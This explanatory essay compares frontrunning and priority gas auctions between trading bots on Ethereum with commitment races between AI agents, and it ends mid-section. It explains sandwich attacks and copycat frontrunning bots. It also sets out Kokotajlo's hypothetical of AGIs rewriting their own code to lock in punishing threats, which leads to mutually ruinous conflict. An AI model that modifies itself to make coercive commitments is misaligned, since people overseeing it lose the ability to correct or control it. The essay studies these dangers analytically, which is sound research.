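# What frontrunning races on public blockchains reveal about commitment races among automated agents

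## What are frontrunning and commitment races?

Frontrunning on a public blockchain means getting one's transaction executed ahead of another that one has seen or anticipated, in order to profit from it. Traders have written programs, or bots, that do this automatically, and since about 2017 the bots have competed to be first. A commitment race, a more abstract idea from game theory and writing about artificial intelligence, is a situation in which each agent gains by binding itself before the others do, even if that means deciding too early. Commitment races between AI systems are for now mostly a subject of argument, but frontrunning races have left a detailed public record that may help us understand them.

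### Transactions, blocks and fees

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share and extend by agreement. Anyone can send it a transaction, which may be a payment or an instruction to a smart contract, a program on the chain that runs without further human help and whose execution every participant can check. On Ethereum, the main setting of the races, transactions take effect in batches called blocks, one every twelve seconds. According to the ethereum.org page *Block proposal*, the protocol pseudo-randomly chooses one validator to propose each block, and a validator is an account with a deposit of at least 32 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency). Before September 2022, miners competed for this job with computing power.

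Transactions in a block run in a strict sequence, which need not be the order in which they arrived. Unlike a stock exchange, a blockchain has no single operator or queue, because computers around the world cannot agree on timestamps that are precise and hard to manipulate. ESMA's *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), an analysis by the European Union's securities regulator, identifies this absence as the root of the problem. Whoever assembles the block chooses the order and can read the transactions first. Transactions that users have sent but nobody has yet placed in a block wait in the mempool, which anyone can read by default. Private mempools show transactions only to particular parties. A few chains have no common pool. In Monad's *Local mempool* design, for example, nodes forward each transaction to the validators who will produce the next blocks.

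The party that orders transactions differs from chain to chain. On Ethereum today, specialised builders assemble most blocks, and the proposer normally chooses the block with the highest payment attached. Rollups, such as Arbitrum and Base, are faster, cheaper chains that record their results on another chain. On most of them, a single server called the sequencer does all the ordering.

Senders can influence their place with money. Every computational step of a transaction uses up units of gas, and the sender pays for each unit:

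fee = units of gas × (base fee + priority fee)

In an example from ethereum.org's *Gas and fees*, a payment of 1 ETH takes 21,000 units of gas. With a base fee of 10 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH) and a priority fee of 2 gwei per unit, the sender pays 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ETH. The protocol destroys the base-fee part and the validator keeps the rest. Senders outbid each other through the priority fee, because the protocol sets the base fee and moves it by at most 12.5% from one block to the next. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) described the first bidding contests, which took place under an earlier system. A sender then named a single gas price, and the miner received all of it. A sender who feared being outbid could also reissue a waiting transaction under the same serial number at a higher price. Only one of the two versions could enter the chain, so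 senders could raise their bids in an open auction that nobody had set out to design.

A transaction can revert, which undoes its effects, but the sender still owes the fee, so arriving second can cost money. Under the typical terms in Base's *Fees, Ordering, and Lifecycle*, a sender pays the normal fee for a transaction that enters a block and reverts, but no execution fee for one that never enters a block.

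The other rule is all-or-nothing execution. A trader can put several trades into one transaction, with an instruction to cancel all of them if any one fails. Daian and colleagues gave the example of a bot that buys a token for 2 ETH on one exchange and sells it for 3 ETH on another. The bot either earns 1 ETH or makes no trade, so it risks only the fee. On a conventional market, one trade may go through and the other fail, leaving the trader with an unwanted asset.

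### How one trade creates a prize for the next

Much of the trading on blockchains goes through automated market makers, which are smart contracts that hold reserves of two assets and trade with anyone at a price set by a formula. The best-known formula appears in a forum post by Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, *Improving front running resistance of x\*y=k market makers*. If the contract holds x of one asset and y of the other, every trade must leave x × y unchanged, apart from the effect of a small fee (for instance 0.3%) that the example below ignores.

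Suppose the pool holds 100 ETH and 600 tokens, so the product is 60,000. The price is 100/600, or about 0.17 ETH per token. A user then pays in 50 ETH. The pool now holds 150 ETH and must keep 400 tokens to preserve the product, so the user receives 200 tokens at an average of 0.25 ETH each. The price for the next buyer is 150/400, or 0.375 ETH per token, more than double the price before the purchase.

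Suppose also that somebody on another exchange is offering 100 tokens at 0.2 ETH each, which nobody wanted while the pool was cheaper. After the user's trade, a bot can buy them for 20 ETH and sell them to the pool for 30 ETH, leaving the pool with 500 tokens and 120 ETH. The bot has made 10 ETH by arbitrage, which means exploiting a difference between two prices for the same thing. If a second bot attempts the same trade one place later in the block, the offer is already gone, so its transaction reverts and it still pays a fee.

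The first taker gets the whole 10 ETH, so it should be willing to pay nearly all of that to go first. According to ethereum.org's *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, traders can pay 90% or more of their revenue in fees for the most competitive arbitrage. The same page describes a trader who turned 1,000 ETH into 1,045 ETH in one transaction by exploiting a price gap between the exchanges Uniswap and Sushiswap. Some prizes come from mistakes. According to Daian and colleagues' reconstruction, someone apparently misplaced a decimal point in November 2018 and offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, and a bot took the difference.

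In these cases the bot acts after the user and does the user no direct harm. In a sandwich attack, by contrast, a bot sees the user's 50 ETH purchase still waiting in the public mempool and places one transaction before it and another after it.

| Step | ETH in pool | Tokens in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 600 | |
| Bot buys with 50 ETH | 150 | 400 | Bot receives 200 tokens |
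| User buys with 50 ETH | 200 | 300 | User receives 100 tokens |
| Bot sells 200 tokens | 120 | 500 | Bot receives 80 ETH |

The bot ends 30 ETH richer, and the user gets 100 tokens instead of the 200 the same money would have bought without the attack. The example exaggerates the loss, because a user can set a limit on how much worse than expected the price may be, and a trade that breaches the limit reverts. If this user had required at least 190 tokens, the attack would have failed. ESMA notes that buyers of meme coins, whose prices swing wildly, typically set loose limits, which makes them favourite targets.

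The risk of a sandwich attack to the attacker depends on how much control they have over transaction order. *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* describes it as riskier than arbitrage, because two separate transactions have to land on either side of a stranger's. ESMA treats it as free of execution risk, but assumes the attacker can submit the transactions as a bundle that is included in full or not at all. The returns are risk-free for a party that controls the order itself, as Chan, Wu and Shi observe of miners in *Mechanism Design for Automated Market Makers*.

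### Maximal extractable value

Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. Daian and colleagues introduced the term as "miner extractable value", and "miner" became "maximal" when Ethereum stopped using mining. Traders who look for these profits are called searchers. They run bots that scan the chain and the mempool for opportunities, and they send transactions to capture them.

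Liquidation is the third main kind, after arbitrage and sandwich attacks. Lending contracts require a borrower to deposit collateral. If the collateral falls too far in value relative to the loan, anyone may repay the debt and receive collateral worth more than the repayment, for example 105 ETH of collateral for repaying 100 ETH. Here too, only the first to act gets the reward. Arbitrage is useful because it brings prices on different exchanges together, and liquidation because it gets lenders their money back, but it is hard to find a similar use for sandwich attacks.

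Some searchers run what *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* describes as generalized frontrunners instead of looking for opportunities themselves. These bots copy any transaction in the mempool that looks profitable, replace the sender's address with their own, and run the copy privately to check whether it makes money. They then submit it with a higher fee, so the original sender may lose the profit.

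In conventional markets, frontrunning usually means that a broker uses knowledge of a client's order to trade ahead of it, which is generally unlawful. One defence of the blockchain version is that pending orders are public, so nobody misuses confidential information. ESMA rejects this defence because the operators of some nodes, relays and applications see users' transactions earlier or better than everyone else. The objection is fair, but it applies less to a bot that reads only the public pool.

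Estimates of the size of the prizes are rough. Flashbots, an organisation that studies MEV and builds software to manage it, put the value that reached Ethereum's validators between September 2022 and early June 2024 at 526,207 ETH, about $1.1 billion. That figure includes ordinary tips but excludes what searchers and builders kept. ESMA calculates that it equals roughly 0.12% of the volume on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges in the same period. The prizes also vary widely. ESMA cites a finding that a fifth of MEV operations brought in 72% of the revenue, and records that revenue rose by about 8,000% over three days in March 2023, when a bank failure shook the dollar-linked token USD Coin.

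### The advantage of binding oneself

The study of commitment races begins with bargaining. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) drew attention to tactics that rest on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows the buyer's valuation, so the buyer can't bluff. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and must forfeit $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would therefore really refuse to pay more than $16,000, and the seller can only accept that price or lose the sale.

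The bet is a commitment, a binding restriction on one's own later actions that others can observe and rely on. It works only if it is observable and irreversible, the conditions Collins gives in *Strategic moves and commitment*. If the seller does not know of the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. If the seller can find the third party, he can offer a modest sum to have the buyer released, and the bargaining starts again. This is why there is interest in commitment devices, which make a commitment enforceable and known to be enforceable. A smart contract that nobody can alter is one candidate.

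Schelling then imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. If each side knows the other's true limit, bargaining becomes a contest to speak first, because the first firm offer leaves the other side no choice but to accept. He next supposed that the parties bargain by letter, so that an offer binds when its author signs it but the other party learns of it only when it arrives. Two letters can then cross in the post, leaving each side bound to a price the other cannot accept, and there is no sale. He added that a party known to be unable to receive messages may have the advantage, because no message can deter him from committing.

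The game of Chicken has the same structure in a simpler form. Two drivers, A and B, head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The numbers below are A's payoff followed by B's. Only their ranking matters to the definition.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A goes straight** | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

Each driver does best to do the opposite of what the other does. If neither driver randomises, the game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which A wins and one in which B wins, and the payoffs favour neither. If A throws the steering wheel out of the window while B is watching, B can only choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −100, so B swerves and A wins.

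If A cannot see what B has done, throwing the wheel out is a gamble. Let p be the chance that B has already thrown out a wheel, and suppose that drivers who keep their wheels swerve. A's expected payoff is (1 − p) × 1 − 100p from committing and −p from keeping the wheel, so committing is better only if p is below 1 in 100. If a crash cost each driver 5 instead of 100, committing would be better for any p below 1 in 5. Blind commitment is therefore most tempting when a crash does less harm, or when a driver believes the other has probably not committed yet.

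### Kokotajlo's two claims

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Kokotajlo (2019) applied this reasoning to advanced AI and made two separate claims.

The first is that consequentialist agents want to make commitments as soon as possible. Kokotajlo uses "consequentialists" to mean agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten another whenever it expects to gain by doing so. It will also give in to a credible threat, however outrageous, whenever resisting would be worse for it. Kokotajlo calls these agents both "bullies" and "cowards". Among them, the first to commit can largely dictate what the later ones do. Concern for reputation often restrains this behavior, since a child who hands over lunch money today invites the same demand tomorrow. Kokotajlo thinks this restraint can fail when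 the stakes are high enough, and even when agents deal with each other repeatedly.

In this claim, "first" depends on which commitments an agent has learned of by the time it chooses, not on clock time. Suppose A binds itself on Monday and B on Tuesday, but B doesn't hear about A's commitment until Wednesday. A committed earlier but gained nothing by it, and the two are in the position of Schelling's correspondents. Kokotajlo was especially concerned with agents that never communicate, and may not share a clock, but infer what the other would do. Such an agent has a motive to settle in advance how it will act whatever it later learns, which amounts to making many commitments at once. It has to decide how long to think before doing so, and he saw constant pressure to cut the thinking short.

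His second claim is that commitments made too soon can be disastrous, sometimes for everyone. Kokotajlo imagined two artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems with broadly human-level ability or more) that each think for a while about bullying, then alter their own code to resist it and punish it heavily. One defines bullying as any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Both are respectable ideas of fairness, but they can give different divisions. When the two systems meet years later, each sees the other's ordinary demand as an attack, and neither can back down. Each committed before it knew about the other and before it had considered what would happen if its standard were not shared.

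Either claim could be true without the other. If every commitment became known instantly, agents would still rush to commit first and the result would be lopsided, but they would not make incompatible commitments. Two agents in no hurry could still make incompatible commitments if neither knew of the other. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy that spreads information faster might prevent incompatible commitments without reducing the rush to be first.

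One objection is that capable agents would foresee these problems and wait. Kokotajlo replied that they would weigh the benefits of learning more against the benefits of being early. The second motive leads them to commit sooner than would otherwise be best, so they may do so before they have the wisdom to do it well. Each agent loses by being patient, even though the group would gain if all of them were. The strength of this reply is that it does not assume the agents are foolish. However, it does not indicate how much sooner they would commit, and the Chicken arithmetic shows that fear of a collision gives them a reason to hold back.

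Another objection is that brutal threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, that others might find the commitment easier to believe, and that some AI systems would be harder to retaliate against. He opened the post by describing its claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held" and ended it unsure whether the problem was a big one. In September 2020, however, he added that he now thought it was among the most important things to think about.

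### Why look at blockchains?

The post contains no data. Its real-life examples are a friend's threat during a board game and a toddler who said she would hold her breath until she got candy. The trading races can supply some of the missing data, however the two kinds of race turn out to be related.

Real money is at stake, and a searcher with a bad strategy loses it. The players are also automated: people write the bots, but the bots act on their own once running. In the contests that Daian and colleagues recorded, rival bids could follow one another within a tenth of a second. Other software agents might behave this way, though no human negotiator does.

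Public blockchains also keep a record of these races. Every transaction that enters a block remains public, including many of the failed attempts, and Daian and colleagues published their code along with hundreds of gigabytes of raw data on the bidding. But the record has gaps. ESMA points out that traders use pseudonyms, that part of the activity takes place on private exchanges or in private mempools, and that different counting methods give figures that are hard to compare. In one study it cites, 32% of sandwich attacks had reached miners by private routes.

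Finally, the rules have changed over time. Ethereum moved from open bidding to private auctions and separated builders from proposers, and the rollups introduced their own ordering rules. Each change allows a before-and-after comparison, with many of the same kinds of player seeking the same kinds of profit. These comparisons are not controlled experiments, because prices and traffic also changed, and the end of mining in September 2022 coincided with a new auction system. More changes are coming. In July 2025, ESMA still thought Ethereum was a long way from building the separation of builders and proposers into the protocol itself. According to *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (Chowdhary, 2026), an upgrade that does this was due on a test network in October 2026. The developers have since set the test for December 15, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade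 Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026), and have not yet set a date for Ethereum's main network.

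## How did trading bots bid against each other for first place on Ethereum?

Before private auctions arrived in 2021, the bots bid against each other publicly, over the network that passes waiting transactions between Ethereum's computers. Daian and colleagues named these contests priority gas auctions (PGAs). Nobody knew in advance when one would end, and the loser usually had to pay something too.

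### Recording the bids

The chain records very little of a bidding war. When a bot replaces its bid with a higher one, the network's computers discard the old bid, so two bots can send 85 bids and leave only two transactions on the chain. To capture the rest, Daian and colleagues modified Geth, a standard Ethereum program, to log waiting transactions, and ran it on six machines in data centres around the world. In nine months they collected 708,385,840 observations of suspected arbitrage bots. Each observation was one computer relaying one transaction to them, and a single bid typically produced hundreds of observations.

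The researchers could not store every transaction on the network, so they kept a list of accounts they suspected were bots. They started with accounts that had already carried out arbitrage on the chain, and added any account that replaced a transaction at around ten times the going gas price. Their scripts then treated bids that fell close together in time as one auction. This method missed bots that were not on the list, and may sometimes have grouped unrelated bots together. But the auctions were a few hours apart on average, and the researchers' manual checks suggested that most of the groupings were right.

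"Flash Boys 2.0" measured the prizes by counting only "pure revenue", which comes from single transactions that make several trades and gain in every asset they touch. It found $6 million of pure revenue by 2019. This is a lower bound because the count covers a limited set of exchanges and leaves out riskier strategies.

The researchers also changed the market they were studying. In August 2017, some of them published a post warning about arbitrage bots. They had tested the idea with their own bot, which captured 58% of the opportunities it tried for. Most of the profitable bots in their later data appeared shortly after that post. They then helped release GasToken, which let traders store gas when it was cheap and use it later. Miners ranked bids by price per unit of gas, so a bot that needed half as much gas could bid twice as much per unit for the same total cost. By 2019, the researchers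 considered GasToken a requirement for competing.

### The auction of 15 November 2018

The best-documented auction began with the misplaced decimal point mentioned earlier. A bot could buy a token called Free Coin for about 0.14 ETH and sell it to the careless trader for 0.93 ETH, a gain of about 0.79 ETH, or $267 at the exchange rate the researchers used. Two bots, A and B, competed for this trade, with A sending 42 bids and B sending 43. The table gives the bids that Daian and colleagues printed in full.

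| Seconds | Bot | Bid (gwei per unit of gas) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | A | 25.10 | Replaced |
| 1.593 | B | 25.00 | Replaced |
| 1.624 | B | 28.75 | Replaced |
| 1.679 | A | 28.81 | Replaced |
| 4.949 | A | 134.02 | Executed first, took the prize |
| 5.599 | B | 133.76 | Executed later, failed |
| 13.383 | A | 5,834.77 | Too late |
| 13.416 | A | 7,716.48 | Too late |
| 13.462 | B | 7,701.08 | Too late |
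| 13.759 | B | 8,856.24 | Too late |

Every bid after a bot's first was a replacement under the same serial number. To prevent flooding, the network's computers passed on a replacement only if it raised the price by a minimum amount. The default minimum was 12.5% in Parity, which Daian and colleagues describe as the most common Ethereum software at the time, and 10% in Geth, according to *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (Qin, Zhou and Gervais, 2021). The minimum applied only to a bot's own previous bid, so a bot could outbid a rival by any margin. A's winning bid was only 0.26 gwei higher than B's, a difference of about one cent for the gas that A used.

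A's transaction used 113,265 units of gas, so A paid:

113,265 × 134.02 gwei ≈ 0.0152 ETH

That is about 2% of the prize. The miner also included B's transaction in the block, because it could collect a fee even though the transaction failed. The transaction stopped early, after using 33,547 units of gas, and cost B about 0.0045 ETH. Losers pay nothing in an ordinary auction and their full bid in an all-pay auction. This was a partial all-pay auction, in which B paid roughly 30% of what it would have paid to win at the same price.

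Bot A won with a bid from the fifth second, although both bots kept bidding until almost the fourteenth. To make a block, a miner first took a snapshot of the waiting transactions, arranged the best-paying ones into a draft, and then searched for the solution to a computational puzzle that would make the block valid. Daian and colleagues infer that the winning miner took its snapshot around the fifth second and found the solution around the fifteenth. The bots could not know that bids made after the snapshot were too late to count.

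Suppose instead that the miner had taken its snapshot just after A's last bid. This did not happen, but the cost is easy to work out:

113,265 × 7,716.48 gwei ≈ 0.874 ETH

Bot A would have paid more than the 0.79 ETH it stood to gain. Any gas price above about 6,960 gwei meant a loss for the winner, and both bots' final bids were well above that.

Bidding more than the prize is worth can make sense, because the loser pays too. Just before its last bid, A's standing bid was 5,834.77 gwei. If A lost at that price, and its failed transaction used as much gas as B's did, it would owe about 0.196 ETH and get nothing. If it won at 7,716.48 gwei, it would lose only about 0.085 ETH overall. The same thing happens in the dollar auction, a classroom game in which the top two bidders must both pay and people end up offering more than a dollar for a dollar.

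B apparently raised its bid by a fixed percentage, while A tried to stay just ahead. If B started at 25 gwei and raised by exactly 15% each time, it would bid 133.76 gwei after 12 raises and 8,856.24 gwei after 42. Both values match the recorded bids to the last digit. After its opening bid, each of A's listed bids is about 0.2% above a value in this sequence. A's winning bid appears in the log before the B bid that it narrowly beat, so A may have been predicting B's next bid.

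### A model of the auction

Daian and colleagues turned these observations into a game with two players, since most of the auctions they saw had two. The prize is worth 1. If the higher bid when the game ends is b, its owner receives 1 − b. The other player, whose last bid was b′, loses ℓ(b′), where ℓ is a loss function that gives the cost of a failed transaction. In the auctions they usually observed, ℓ(b′) was less than b′. The model has three other main features:

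- **Random ending.** The game stops when a miner takes the bids for the next block. The chance that it has stopped by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), where 1/λ, the average wait, was about 15 seconds. The time already elapsed makes no difference. At any moment, the chance that the game will end within the next 0.4 seconds is about 2.6%.
- **Latency.** Player i sees a rival's bid only after a delay of Δᵢ, measured relative to the miners, who tend to have the best connections.
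- **Limits on raising.** A player must wait at least δ between its own bids, and must raise by at least the network's minimum. It can't lower a bid.

The random ending makes it worthwhile to bid repeatedly. If the bots knew exactly when the block would close, they would all wait until the last moment and bid when it was too late for anyone to respond. That would amount to a sealed-bid auction, in which bidders can't see one another's bids before the winner is chosen. If losing were free, two equally informed bidders in such an auction would each offer almost the whole prize. Under a random ending, a bot that waits may miss the block, while a bot that opens with a very high bid may pay far more than it needed to, so it makes sense to start low and climb. Daian and colleagues therefore expected sealed bids to become normal on chains with predictable block times. Ethereum has had predictable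 block times since it gave up mining.

### Ignoring a rival, reacting to it, or taking turns

The simplest strategy observed was blind raising, in which a bot increases its bid by a fixed percentage, commonly 12.5%, 21% or 70%, on a fixed schedule, whatever its rival does. In reactive counterbidding, which seems more sensible, the bot waits until it sees a higher bid, then answers with the smallest raise that beats it and meets the network's minimum. It gives up when another raise would cost more than losing.

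If the reacting bot has no latency, it usually does well. The blind bot leads only for the short period δ before the reacting bot can bid again. Let r be what the blind bot would expect to earn without a rival, and c a fixed cost of losing. The reacting bot makes money on average if

e^(−λδ) × r − (1 − e^(−λδ)) × c > 0

The first term is the gain multiplied by the chance that no block arrives during the gap, and the second is the loss multiplied by the chance that one does. With a gap of 0.4 seconds and an average wait of 15 seconds for a block, the reacting bot comes out ahead on average unless the loss is more than about 37 times the gain.

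High latency reverses the result. Suppose a blind bot opens at 100 and raises by 15% every 0.2 seconds, while its rival opens at 80 and sees each bid half a second late.

| Seconds | Latest bid the reacting bot has seen | Its answer | Blind bot's bid by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0 | 100.1 | 132.3 |
| 0.7 | 115.0 | 115.1 | 152.1 |
| 0.9 | 132.3 | 132.4 | 174.9 |

By the time the reacting bot outbids the blind bot, the blind bot has already raised its bid again. The reacting bot is therefore never in the lead, and it loses no matter when the block arrives. Daian and colleagues proved more generally that if a bot's latency is longer than the minimum gap between bids, then for any fixed rule it uses to react, some schedule of blind raises has the advantage over it. The blind bot gains by not waiting for information that would be out of date when it arrived. The result depends on the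 rule being predictable, because the blind bot must choose raises large enough to stay ahead of the other bot's replies. The advantage is also only relative, and a steep schedule can still be expensive for the winner if the block is slow to arrive.

In the remaining strategy, two bots cooperate by taking turns at regular intervals, each raising the bid by the minimum. Each leads about half the time, so has about an even chance of being in front when the game ends, and the price stays low for both. If one bids early or raises too much, the other immediately bids so high that nobody can profit, a punishment game theorists call a grim trigger.

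A threat like this works only if the other side notices cheating quickly. Daian and colleagues estimated that bots took turns of about 0.4 seconds and had a latency of about 0.1 seconds. A bot that cheated would hold the lead for an extra tenth of a second before it was punished, with a less than 0.7% chance of a block in that time, and would lose all its later turns. They calculated that under these conditions cooperation was the better choice at every stage. This makes it a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. With two-second turns and a three-second delay before punishment, cheating is more profitable and cooperation breaks down.

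In the model, punishing costs no more than conceding because the loser's cost is fixed at c. A bot that bids 1 + c for a prize of 1 and wins loses c, the same as if it had conceded. In a real auction, the cost of losing rises with the bid. A bot that bid the whole prize as a punishment and was then outbid would owe perhaps 30% of the prize, so the threat is less believable than the proof implies.

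### How much the bots kept, and why

The winners of these bidding wars kept a good deal of the money. Across 138,948 pure revenue transactions, the median winner kept 65% of the revenue after paying for gas, though most of those winners had no visible rival. In the contested cases, many profits were close to zero, but the winner still kept more than half of the revenue on average. These figures somewhat overstate the bots' profits because they leave out the cost of servers and of auctions the same bots had lost. They also don't measure how much the races wasted across the market or whether they put Ethereum's security at risk.

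Early on, most bots raised their bids no more than ten times in an auction. Later they raised many more times and waited less before each raise. Theraises also got smaller, until almost all the bots typically raised by either 12.5%, the minimum that Parity allowed, or 15%.

Daian and colleagues interpreted the small raises and healthy profits as signs that the bots were drifting towards tacit cooperation, at the miners' expense. They did not claim that the bots cooperated perfectly or followed the model's exact equilibrium, and they noted that no explicit agreement was necessary. Bots that repeatedly bid against each other could have learned that large raises only reduced both sides' profits. This is plausible because a few bots dominated the market for months at a time.

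The evidence that the bots were cooperating is fairly weak. Ordinary competition should also produce minimum raises, because a bot responding to a rival's bid never offers more than it needs to. Falling latencies fit both accounts, since a faster bot can detect cheating sooner but can also win more races. Some bots settled on raises of 15%, above the level that the cooperative model predicts, and Ari Juels, presenting the work of Daian and colleagues in a talk, said the team did not completely understand why. The most distinctive sign of a grim trigger would be a bot that raised its bid to the full value of the prize after its rival broke the pattern. The published measurements cover the size and speed of raises and do not establish that this happened.

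The November auction does not fit the cooperative account well. Its two bots raised their bids by only about 15% at a time, but they did so several times a second and passed the break-even price in less than 14 seconds, which was shorter than the average block time. A kept 98% of the prize because the miner had stopped looking at new bids after five seconds. The miner collected 0.02 ETH from the two bots. It would have collected about 1.26 ETH if it had included their last bids instead and if B's winning transaction had used as much gas as A's. Miners therefore had a strong reason to update their draft blocks more often, and some of the bots' profit may have depended on the miners being slow.

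### Opening high to deter rivals

Later evidence suggests that many traders avoided raising their bids altogether. In *Price Discovery on Decentralized Exchanges*, Capponi, Jia and Yu (2024) studied informed traders, whose trades tend to predict where the price is going. Their data covered four heavily traded token pairs on the exchange Uniswap from November 2020. In a public mempool, a high fee gets an informed trader's transaction executed sooner, but anyone watching can infer from the fee that the trade is probably worth copying.

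The informed traders bid high anyway. Capponi and colleagues flagged trades as having excessively high fees if they exceeded the 75th percentile of fees in their block by more than 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, a standard test for outliers. To find out how many of these trades came from bidding wars, they searched mempool records for earlier versions. They counted a trade as part of an escalating auction if the same sender had submitted it under the same serial number, with a lower bid, within the previous five blocks.

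| Token pair | High-fee trades that escalated | Other trades that escalated |
|---|---|---|
| ETH–USDT | 12.05% | 2.32% |
| WBTC–ETH | 15.21% | 3.39% |
| AAVE–ETH | 18.28% | 4.61% |
| LINK–ETH | 26.71% | 4.94% |

Escalation was four or five times as common among the high-fee trades as among the others, but between 73% and 88% of the high-fee trades had no earlier, lower bid on record. Capponi and colleagues concluded that most of these traders were jump bidding, or opening with a high bid to discourage competitors. The journal version, *Price discovery on decentralized exchanges* (Capponi, Jia and Yu, 2026), retains this conclusion.

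A high opening bid can deter a rival because a losing bidder still pays part of its bid. Suppose the prize is 1 ETH and a loser pays 30% of its last bid, as in November 2018. If the opening bid is 0.05 ETH, a rival that barely tops it risks 0.015 ETH to gain 0.95 ETH, and should enter if it has even a 2% chance of winning. If the opening bid is 0.5 ETH, the rival risks 0.15 ETH to gain 0.5 ETH, and needs at least a 23% chance. A high opening bid also suggests that the first trader values the trade highly and will keep bidding. Outbidding a well-informed trader brings the risk of the winner's curse, since that trader may have dropped out because the prize was not worth the price.

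The measurements support the claim that most high bidders did not reach their final bid by raising earlier ones, although the method could have missed some escalation because computers on the network do not always pass on bids that a sender quickly replaces. The measurements are less conclusive about why traders bid high. Capponi and colleagues acknowledge that traders in a hurry also do so, for example when they must sell to repay a loan. Others may have expected no competition and wanted to be sure of a place in a crowded block. But the researchers found that many of these fees were far above what a trader needed to get into the block, which suggests that congestion does not explain all of them. When they removed the trades with excessively high fees, the lasting effect of high-fee trading on prices fell by about a third, which suggests that informed traders had made a good share of those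 trades.

The contrast with the earlier bidding wars may come from the kind of prize. Everyone could see the Free Coin mistake and calculate its value, so a high opening bid revealed nothing and was unlikely to scare anyone off. A trader with private information can hope that nobody else has noticed the opportunity. Qin and colleagues estimate that at least 19% of sandwich attacks had gone beyond five rounds of bidding, which fits this explanation because the target of a sandwich attack is also visible to every bot.

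Capponi and colleagues also provide a simple model in which traders keep part of the prize without cooperating. Each of two traders learns of an opportunity worth a with probability p, and neither knows whether the other has learned of it. The lowest fee that secures a place in the block is κ. If both were certain to know, they would bid the full value a. When they are uncertain, each trader who learns of the opportunity picks a bid at random between κ and pa + (1 − p)κ, and expects to keep (1 − p)(a − κ). If there is an even chance of a rival, that is half of what the opportunity is worth after the basic fee. The model leaves out repeated bids and payments by losers, but it shows that bots need not cooperate to make a median profit of 65%, since doubt about whether anyone else is bidding could produce a similar profit.

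### Priority gas auctions after the open bidding wars

Similar auctions are still running. Base ranks transactions largely by priority fee, and a September 2026 vote approved a priority gas auction for Arbitrum One too. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) models the modern version as a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays its whole bid and each loser pays a fraction. Losers still pay something, as they did in the earlier auctions, but bidders can no longer watch their rivals raise bids.

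They also studied Base's July 2025 switch from one auction every two seconds to ten auctions of 200 milliseconds each. Comparing 3,032 searcher addresses with 8,053 similarly active addresses that did not compete for priority, they estimated that the change cut searchers' priority fees by 0.187 gwei per unit of gas, or 59% of the earlier average. In their model, fees fall because prices have less time to drift apart during a shorter auction, which makes the typical prize smaller, and because fewer rivals arrive in time to bid for it. The comparison assumes that both groups' fees would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is hard to verify because the second group paid almost nothing to begin with.

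Shorter auctions may make speed matter more. In *An Anatomy of (On-Chain) Crypto Trading*, Yu (2025) describes Ethereum traders as competing on fees instead of speed, but argues that fee bidding becomes more like first-come, first-served ordering as blocks get faster. The bots of 2018, however, competed on both fees and speed. On Base, the higher bid nearly always won, even at 200 milliseconds. Anchuri and colleagues found that it lost to a lower bid that had arrived earlier in at most 1.9% to 2.7% of contested opportunities, weighted by value.

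## Is a frontrunning race a commitment race?

A frontrunning race is mostly not a commitment race, although the two share more than the advantage of being first. A bot racing to take an arbitrage wants a profit that is available to whoever arrives first, while an agent racing to lock in a demand wants to change what someone else will accept. Smart contracts can also enforce threats, which brings blockchains much closer to Kokotajlo's problem, but the known examples are mainly theoretical.

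### Three kinds of race

In a preemption game, each player would like to wait but fears that a rival will move first. Suppose two firms can buy a machine that is worth 60 to whichever installs it first and nothing to the other. Its price starts at 100 and falls by 10 a year. A firm without a rival would wait for the price to fall well below 60. But if one firm plans to buy at 30, the other has a reason to buy at 40, which gives the first a reason to buy at 50, and so on. One of them therefore buys when the price reaches about 60, and gains almost nothing.

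Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption leaves two competing firms with equal gains, whichever goes first. This result does not generally extend to more than two firms. They also found that if the advantage of going first is small enough, both firms can adopt late, which is the best outcome they can share.

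Arbitrage has this structure. A price gap may widen if left alone, and every bot would rather collect a wider one, but a bot that waits will probably find the gap closed. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that an arbitrarily small head start can be enough to preempt rivals under some conditions, depending on whether a firm that has fallen behind can leapfrog the leader. In Ethereum's open auctions, a bot could leapfrog its rival with one higher bid. Under first-come, first-served ordering, a higher bid does not help, so a tiny advantage in speed can decide the race.

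In an all-pay contest, contestants compete on how much they spend rather than when they act, and they pay whether or not they win. The priority gas auctions were partly all-pay contests. A frontrunning race can be both a preemption game and an all-pay contest, since the bots must decide when to act and how much to spend.

In a bargaining game, the prize exists only if the players agree, and an early demand can change what the other side will agree to. Schelling's house sale and the conflicts in *The Commitment Races problem* are both games of this kind.

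### Dividing 100

Suppose two agents, A and B, can share 100 if they agree on a division. Each may lock in a demand for 70 or stay flexible. Two flexible agents split the money equally, and a flexible agent that faces a locked demand accepts the remaining 30. The table gives A's share followed by B's.

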